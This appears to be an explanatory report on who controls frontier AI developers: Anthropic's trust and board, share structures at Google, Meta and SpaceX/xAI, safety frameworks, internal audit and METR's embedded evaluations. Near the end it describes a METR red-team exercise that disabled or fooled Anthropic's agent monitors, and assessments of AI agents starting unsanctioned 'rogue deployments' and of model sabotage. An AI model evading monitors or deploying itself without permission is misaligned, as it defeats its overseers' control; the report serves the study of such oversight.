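Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the Trust, is the only original trustee who remains. Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation and Paul Christiano left early on, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The fourth current trustee appears to be Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist who joined in 2025. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

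Christiano was known for his work in technical AI safety. None of these later trustees has a similar background, although Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A good governance body may be enough for choosing directors, which mostly takes good judgement about people, but it is less helpful if the trustees ever have to decide whether management's assessment of a model is wrong.

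The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a technology executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board. loops infers that the Trust also appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official, because the other seats belonged to other stockholders. The Trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026. Anthropic then announced that Trust appointees made up a majority of the board, four of its seven members.

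That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and on 7 October loops reported that the Trust had still not replaced him. Its appointees were then three of six directors. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So if the three Trust appointees had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The Trust has the right to elect a majority, but unless it has filled the seat since then, its appointees are only half of the sitting board.

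### Who decides about models

Anthropic meant to keep the Trust out of everyday decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement explicitly denies trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it expected trustees to focus mainly on long-range issues, such as ensuring that the company's leaders have incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put speed to market above everything else.

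Decisions about particular models fall under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Under the version in force in 2025, staff tested whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and wrote up the evidence that the safeguards were good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether to go ahead. They had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Trust before deployment, but did not need consent from either. Changes to the policy itself needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

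Version 3, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. It still leaves decisions about models to management, but it relies much more on two kinds of public document. A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out planned improvements in areas such as security and alignment. Anthropic treats these as goals on which it will publicly grade itself, rather than as binding commitments.

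These documents give outsiders more to criticise and trustees a regular account of the risks. But the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable also oversee the report that describes it. Similarly, under the 2025 rules, staff could report suspected non-compliance anonymously, but the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved decisions about models. The policy did promise to protect staff from retaliation, though, and to give them a route to members of the board for reports about the officer's own conduct.

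The board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in late October as Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. The committee's powers are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for sending decisions such as a model's release to the board. Corporate law already lets the board overrule the chief executive, but without such a mandate, management may be able to release a model without asking the directors first.

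The Trust has one way of addressing the public, a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report is the first in a planned annual series and assesses the company's progress towards its stated purpose. This is more than Delaware law requires. But the company publishes the report, and loops notes that the Trust has no duty to make public filings itself. If the trustees disagreed sharply with management, outsiders might first learn of it from a change of directors.

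### The stockholders' override

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics have worried about this for years. Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". It gives investors a remedy if, for instance, the trustees start choosing directors who damage the company for no good reason.

Anthropic's defence is that the Trust is an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, because by then the company should have more experience with the design and the stakes will be higher. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes anyway, along with either the stockholders or the board. Morley and colleagues specify that the trustees and the board could make changes without the stockholders only until the Trust gained the right to elect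 a majority of directors. This limit kept trustees from rewriting their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.

This reasoning is sensible, but its value depends on numbers Anthropic left out of its explanation. A 60% threshold would offer little protection if three or four investors held most of the votes, while a 90% threshold might be almost impossible to reach. Trustees may also hesitate to use powers that they know stockholders can take away, especially if the threshold is low.

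As of 7 October 2026, the trust agreement was still unpublished. loops searched the company's charter for the override and found no provision that would let other stockholders overrule the Trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement. This seems to conflict with the account by Morley and colleagues, who wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts share one set of amendment procedures. The charter may have changed since they wrote, or loops may have misread it.

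The charter also refers to a voting agreement that the Trust seems to have joined. This agreement was also unpublished in October, and loops says it might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the Trust could be less independent than its share rights suggest, even if stockholders never use the override.

The complaint about secrecy therefore looks stronger than the complaint about the override itself. A self-appointing group of five people can make mistakes, and it is reasonable for someone to be able to correct them. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". OpenAI, by contrast, lets only the Foundation's own board give up the Foundation's Class N rights. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the agreements, and loops expected that the listing might make them public.

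### What the listing changed

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June and published a full version on 26 October. It then sold shares at $83 each. Zinner puts the proceeds at about $117 billion after fees, including money from a private sale to seven technology companies, among them Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

The listing left Class T unchanged, so the Trust can still elect a majority of the board. The founders can now fill the other three seats by themselves, because a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, together carry the other 49.9%. Before the listing, investors had their own seat, which Razavi held in October. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how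 to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

Anthropic's largest outside investors, Amazon with about 14.6% of the stock and Google with about 13.4%, have almost no votes because both hold Class N shares, which don't vote on general matters. This makes an investor revolt against the Trust much less likely. OpenAI also uses the name "Class N" for its Foundation's governance shares, which are very different.

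But thezvi finds another coalition in the filing, the founders and employees, who together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters but no claim on profits. The number of these shares each employee receives depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

A similar coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The people with the most votes at Anthropic have promised to give away much of their money, which should weaken the financial motive. They could still make the same decision out of loyalty to the founders or a belief that Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

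The founders also have some influence over who becomes a trustee. Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. Trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, so she learns of each choice in advance, though her seat doesn't let her veto it. The chief executive also has a right to be consulted.

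The founders' special share may not be permanent. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, a structure companies have often used to slow hostile takeovers. The Trust would then be the company's most powerful voter. If the Trust lost its Class T stock to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

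The listing also made it easier to sue over the balancing duty, since the threshold for listed companies is $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Anthropic has warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, even if that reduces their near-term returns, so they would have little basis for claiming surprise if it does. An investor who thinks the board has neglected safety could also sue, although Delaware's lenient standard would make it hard to win against the directors.

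Suppliers can pressure Anthropic without holding any votes. Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon more than $100 billion each for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. If a board majority chosen by the Trust held back an important model, Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe these payments. Zinner found no sign that a supplier has used its contracts to influence the company. The money from the listing would cover the first year's commitments, so the directors could more easily accept a delay.

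## Google, Meta and xAI: safety rules under a parent company or a founder

Google, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of the special shares that let a charity or a trust elect directors at OpenAI and Anthropic. At all three, founders hold most of the votes through shares that also entitle them to profits. Safety depends on policies that management writes, under a board that the founders can elect. At Meta and xAI, the controlling founder is also the chief executive.

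### Who holds the votes

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes on 6 April. Their combined 52.7% was enough to choose all ten directors. Alphabet (2026) expected a later stock sale to reduce the Class B shares' total vote by only about a tenth of a percentage point from its April level, to 58.83%.

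Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. The founders also don't run the company. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, has less than 1% of the votes. If he ignored a serious safety problem, the board could dismiss him without his consent.

Mark Zuckerberg, a founder of Meta and its chairman and chief executive, controls the company. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares on 24 April 2026. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they had about 61% of the votes with 13.5% of the shares. Zuckerberg holds most of the Class B votes. Meta warns investors about his control of "a majority of the voting power", in a passage that the investor coalition ICCR (2026) quotes.

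A 2026 shareholder proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share within about seven years, and Boardroom Alpha records that the board opposed it. Zuckerberg can defeat any such proposal by himself. ICCR supported a more modest proposal that Meta publish separate vote counts for each class of share, which would show how the other shareholders had voted.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which absorbed it on 2 February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the sale at about 82%. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders also elect a majority of the board as a separate class. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which objected to the structure, put that majority at 51% of the directors and pointed out that the right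 lasts as long as a single Class B share exists. So Musk could sell most of his stock and still choose most of the directors, provided he kept the majority of whatever Class B shares remained.

Only a majority of SpaceX's Class B votes can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive, under a provision quoted in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). He holds that majority, so nobody can remove him without his consent. In their *Letter to SpaceX*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who represent large public pension funds in New York and California, called these arrangements more restrictive than Meta's or Alphabet's. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX also adopted "controlled company" status, which exempts it from some stock-exchange rules.

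SpaceX's Class B shares are legally similar to OpenAI's Class N shares, because both let their holders elect most of the board regardless of how other shareholders vote. At SpaceX the chief executive holds that right, while at OpenAI a charitable foundation holds it and can use it against the chief executive.

### Two attempts at a different structure

DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014. Its founders then spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure, and considered a nonprofit model. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May, and DeepMind remained wholly owned by its parent.

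Timing probably explains much of the failure. Anthropic created its Trust's shares while it was still young and raising money, and its investors bought in on those terms. DeepMind's founders asked Google to give up control it had already paid for. They also had no equivalent of the attorneys general who pressed OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in charge.

xAI briefly had a public purpose in its charter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, describes what happened. xAI began as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, the following month. Its purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". In May 2024 it gave up the status without announcing the change. But it went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation, starting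 with the lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024 and most recently in May 2025. The change became public only after that.

How much protection xAI lost is debatable, because its public purpose was so broad that it would have ruled out very few decisions, and Musk controlled the company with or without it. The loss of information is clearer, since Nevada requires benefit corporations to disclose annual reports on their public benefit, although they can leave out directors' pay and proprietary material.

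### Three safety frameworks

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these frameworks with those of nine other companies, as they stood in December 2025. All three developers set capability thresholds and conditions under which they would not release a model. Their frameworks differ in the dangers they cover and in what happens before release.

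Google DeepMind's framework covered the widest range of dangers of the three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For each danger, staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Google calls these "Critical Capability Levels", and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards.

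Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and lists the scenarios that could produce them, such as a small group with little training carrying out complex laboratory work. Staff then judge whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. The framework requires Meta to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if Meta cannot reduce the risk.

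The word "uniquely" could let Meta argue that a model able to guide an amateur through a dangerous procedure enables nothing unique if a rival has already released an equally capable one. This may be a fair account of how much difference one release makes, but if every developer reasoned this way, the first careless release would lower the standard for all of them.

xAI's framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and relied heavily on scores in quantitative tests. An outsider can check a numerical limit more easily than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", provided the developer publishes the results. The disadvantage is that a score depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. METR did not list xAI among the developers that had committed to eliciting a model's full capabilities, or among those with a timetable for testing.

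METR also included Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI, in its list of developers with conditions for halting development. Under xAI's framework, worrying results could stop a release but not necessarily work on the model. This would matter if a model became dangerous during internal testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

The people who apply these rules work for the developers. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind assigned reviews to internal councils, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Meta's framework from the same month left approval to a leadership team. In August 2025, xAI planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. A chief executive can normally overrule or replace these employees unless the board intervenes.

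Alphabet's board has some means to intervene. In October 2025 it created a Risk and Compliance Committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Board chair John Hennessy linked the change partly to new issues raised by generative AI. Alphabet's committees can hire outside advisers at the company's expense without asking management, so this one could have specialists examine a Gemini model. However, Alphabet's summary of the committee's duties does not mention approving or delaying models.

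In 2026 a shareholder proposed that Alphabet strengthen its board's oversight of AI. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that the full board already had ultimate responsibility for AI risks, that its committees provided more focused oversight, and that its directors had enough technical knowledge to manage without a "prescriptive" rule. The last point has some force because two of the directors are distinguished scientists, but even they would need to be told what happened in a particular test. The proposal failed at the June meeting, as did the nine other shareholder proposals.

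Under California's SB 53, an AI company can face penalties if it doesn't follow its published safety framework, regardless of who owns it. This limits even a controlling founder whom other shareholders cannot outvote, although the founder can still approve a weaker framework.

### What the Safety Index records

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison of all five developers. The institute collects evidence on a range of indicators, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade the companies. Under the indicator for company structure, the institute wrote in a late 2025 edition that OpenAI and Anthropic had an "uncommon governance structure", and gave each several paragraphs on its mission, its directors and the limits on its investors. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta read, in full, "For-profit company (part of Google)" and "For-profit company".

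The indicator shows the main difference, which is that only OpenAI and Anthropic have given a body with a public mission the power to choose directors. But it describes governance rather than measuring it, and it leaves out much of what decides who wins a dispute. Meta's entry omits Zuckerberg's voting majority, and Google DeepMind's omits that Alphabet's founders need each other's votes, so a reader could not tell from these entries why Pichai is easier to dismiss than Zuckerberg.

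The long entries also leave out important facts. The OpenAI entry says that the Foundation controls the company and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees its safety practices, but not that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Anthropic entry explains how the Trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board, but the Trust can have that right before its appointees fill those seats. The xAI entry does not cover the merger with SpaceX, which put xAI under a structure that protects Musk from dismissal.

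So the indicator is better evidence of what a company has promised in its legal documents than of how well it would handle a dangerous model. A company with an unusual charter and an inattentive board could look better on it than an ordinary company with a strict board.

### An auditor inside the company

Developers without a governance share can still give their directors better information. One way is through internal audit, which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Banks and listed companies already use them widely. Outside specialists test particular models at AI developers and certify some security practices, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that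 anyone checks whether a company as a whole follows its own safety framework.

A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The audits could cover the model, the systems around it, and the people who make the decisions. If a developer promised that its model would refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, auditors at the model level would check whether the tests of those refusals reflect how the model behaves. At the system level, they would check whether the monitoring would catch someone who got round the refusals and whether staff would respond in time. At the governance level, they would find out who approved the release and whether that person had seen the test results.

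Each kind of audit misses something. Results from auditing a model go out of date quickly because attackers find new methods and developers change their models. An audit of the monitoring system can't show how often attacks succeed in the first place. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but a company can have good procedures and still behave badly in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had failed to fix known weaknesses, which attackers then used.

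The company could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company well and can examine secret material without taking it outside, but they may appear to be reviewing their own work, especially if they recently helped design the safeguards they are auditing. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information, knows less about the technology, and may want to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. The arrangement can also change over time. The British bank Monzo started with outside auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

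Audits are harder to time for AI developers than for banks. High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. Because several models could come out between audits, they suggest adding quick reviews that take six to eight weeks, and repeating audits more often after a serious incident. Even a quick review could delay a launch if the company waited for the result.

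### Reporting to a board the founder elects

Internal audit depends on a board that can act on bad news. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve in companies led by their founders, a concern the legal scholar Jonas Schuett had raised in 2024. The problem is particularly awkward when a founder controls the company, because the founder may choose the people who read the report on his or her own conduct.

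If an auditor at Meta found that Zuckerberg had approved a model before staff finished its safety tests, the report would go to a board that he chairs and whose members depend on his votes. The board outranks the chief executive, so the directors could still tell him to delay the release, but they would decide knowing that he could replace them at the next election. At SpaceX, the directors could not even threaten Musk with dismissal, because only the Class B shareholders can remove him.

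An audit looks more promising at Alphabet than at Meta. A report criticising Pichai would go to a board with an independent chair and a majority of independent directors, and Pichai doesn't have the votes to replace any of them. The auditor would face the same difficulty as at Meta only if Page and Brin both supported the decision the report criticised.

Even at Meta or SpaceX, internal audit could catch many failures that the founder would want to fix. An engineer might skip a test to meet a deadline, or a monitoring team might ignore alarms because there are too many of them. Zuckerberg and Musk have no obvious reason to defend such mistakes, and may never hear of them from managers. A written report would also make it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know about the failures.

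The auditor has much less influence over a risk that the founder understands and has decided to take. In that case, someone outside the founder's control would need to see the findings. Outside specialists who worked on the audit might be able to object publicly, but only if their contracts allowed it. Caputo's proposed safeguards for safety teams, such as a guaranteed budget and protection from dismissal, would also help the chief audit executive, as long as the founder could not persuade the board to withdraw them.

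### The case for a founder who can wait

Founder control may also help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a model can do so without worrying that shareholders will remove them. Suppose a developer holds back an important model for three months of testing and its share price falls by 10%. If thousands of investors own the company and none has control, a hedge fund could buy a small stake, blame the delay for the fall and campaign for new directors. At Meta, the campaign would fail unless Zuckerberg supported it. He would lose a lot of money on paper, but he would keep his job and could let the tests finish.

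Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models that year over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay is evidence that a controlling founder does not always put speed first. It is weaker evidence that founder control is a safeguard, because a company with ordinary voting rights might have done the same.

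Alphabet's defence of its voting structure only partly supports this argument. Its board says the structure provides long-term stability and the "strategic flexibility necessary to lead" in a competitive industry. Stability could help a company accept a delay, but flexibility to lead could just as easily mean spending heavily on a new model and releasing it before anyone else.

Extra votes also do not protect a founder from every kind of pressure. Researchers can leave for a rival, and customers can switch to a model that is already available. A founder who resists this pressure still decides alone when to release a model. Meta's other shareholders could not have forced Zuckerberg to release the Muse model early or to delay it.

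## METR inside Anthropic: an audit with employee-like access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR is a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The six are embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems, documents and staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks and safety practices, but it can remove certain kinds of information.

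METR used to have far less access. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned readers not to think that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude. To judge GPT-4 reliably, METR would have had to test the final version and train the model further itself, and it had no formal agreement with any developer that guaranteed such access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

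### From reviewing reports to testing defences

METR's early work with Anthropic was mostly checking documents that Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) reviewed the report and found its redactions justified on balance.

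The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR worked from an unredacted copy, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented". METR also promised to publish an updated review if changes in Anthropic's final public version affected METR's opinion. Without such a promise, a company could get a favourable review of one text and publish another.

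METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February Risk Report had a section on the risk that AI would take over AI research, based partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The section also relied on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

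So a reviewer that Anthropic invited was willing to reject part of the company's case in public. But such reviewers start from the company's argument, and may never learn about problems the company hasn't noticed or doesn't mention.

Another exercise that spring came closer to an independent test, although an Anthropic employee had proposed it. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the attack almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard. It still found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic,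 or at least to the published record.

### A pilot with four companies

METR also wanted to assess whole companies, because pre-release tests miss what a model might do inside the company before release. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each developer regularly and combine the assessments into a public report on the industry.

The first of these, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), appeared in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

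Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use in public. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that the companies "had no editorial control" over the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes after their comments.

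Before approving the use of its information, any company could also withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Being able to withdraw gave the companies some leverage, since METR would have lost months of work on any company that did.

METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it depends on strong working relationships with developers and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

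Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution, so that admission is not very damaging. Avoiding comparisons is worse for the public, because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. A commenter on METR's summary thought the whole problem arose because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

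### The fight over who controls publication

Dario Amodei went further in an essay of 12 September 2026, which called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators. He wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Anthropic soon named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or publish.

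Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, while it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

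The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. This fear is reasonable because people change jobs, and secrets could also leak through a security breach. In an August notice in its *Updates*, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

However, two of the remedies under discussion would have made audits worse. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which might discourage staff from speaking openly. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR learns what normal practice is partly by seeing several companies, and few people are qualified to do this work, so a ban could leave some developers with weaker evaluators.

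More than 200 outside researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for reviewers against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access. Anthropic announced its new terms the next day.

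### What Anthropic agreed to in October

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes how they differ:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object |
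| Third (METR only) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report, and in October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards, so evaluators may gain both as Anthropic comes to trust them. That makes sense for security, but it also means a new evaluator has to satisfy Anthropic before gaining the right to criticise it freely.

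The six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations may be more useful than the laptops, because an evaluator who hears about a failed test can ask for records that nobody would have thought to send.

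Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. For example, if METR found that a design change had made a model harder to monitor, and Anthropic redacted the passage as architectural detail, METR could announce that it considered the redaction unjustified. Readers would then know to ask about the missing passage, even though METR couldn't describe the change.

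CNA describes the three kinds of information as off limits to METR, but a shorter CNA report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, treats them as grounds for redaction. The difference is important because METR could miss the problem in the example entirely if it can't see the model's architecture. If it can see the architecture but not publish the details, it can still take the design into account in its conclusions.

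### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's most detailed study of Anthropic came out on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study had begun well before the October arrangement and was separate from the embedded evaluators. Its terms were less favourable to METR, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The study is therefore good evidence of what METR can learn from deep access, but it doesn't test the narrower redaction right that Anthropic accepted in October.

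METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. If AI greatly speeds up the development of the next AI, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared safeguards.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff interviewed employees and studied internal data on training methods, computing power, test results for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's summary, gives METR's reasons for expecting little acceleration. Returns to research usually diminish, and progress depends on adding computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably need a large increase in something else.

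METR nevertheless concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

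METR is less certain than this interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, a year of work would produce less than 16 months of progress at the old pace, while at 3 it would produce three years' worth. Members of the team also disagreed, and "about twice" is the view of most of them.

The cause is harder to establish, though METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this estimate is highly uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers rather than doing the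 research alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher may write code in a tenth of the time and still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish. METR had rejected Anthropic's survey evidence in May, and it was right to be equally suspicious of these much more dramatic answers.

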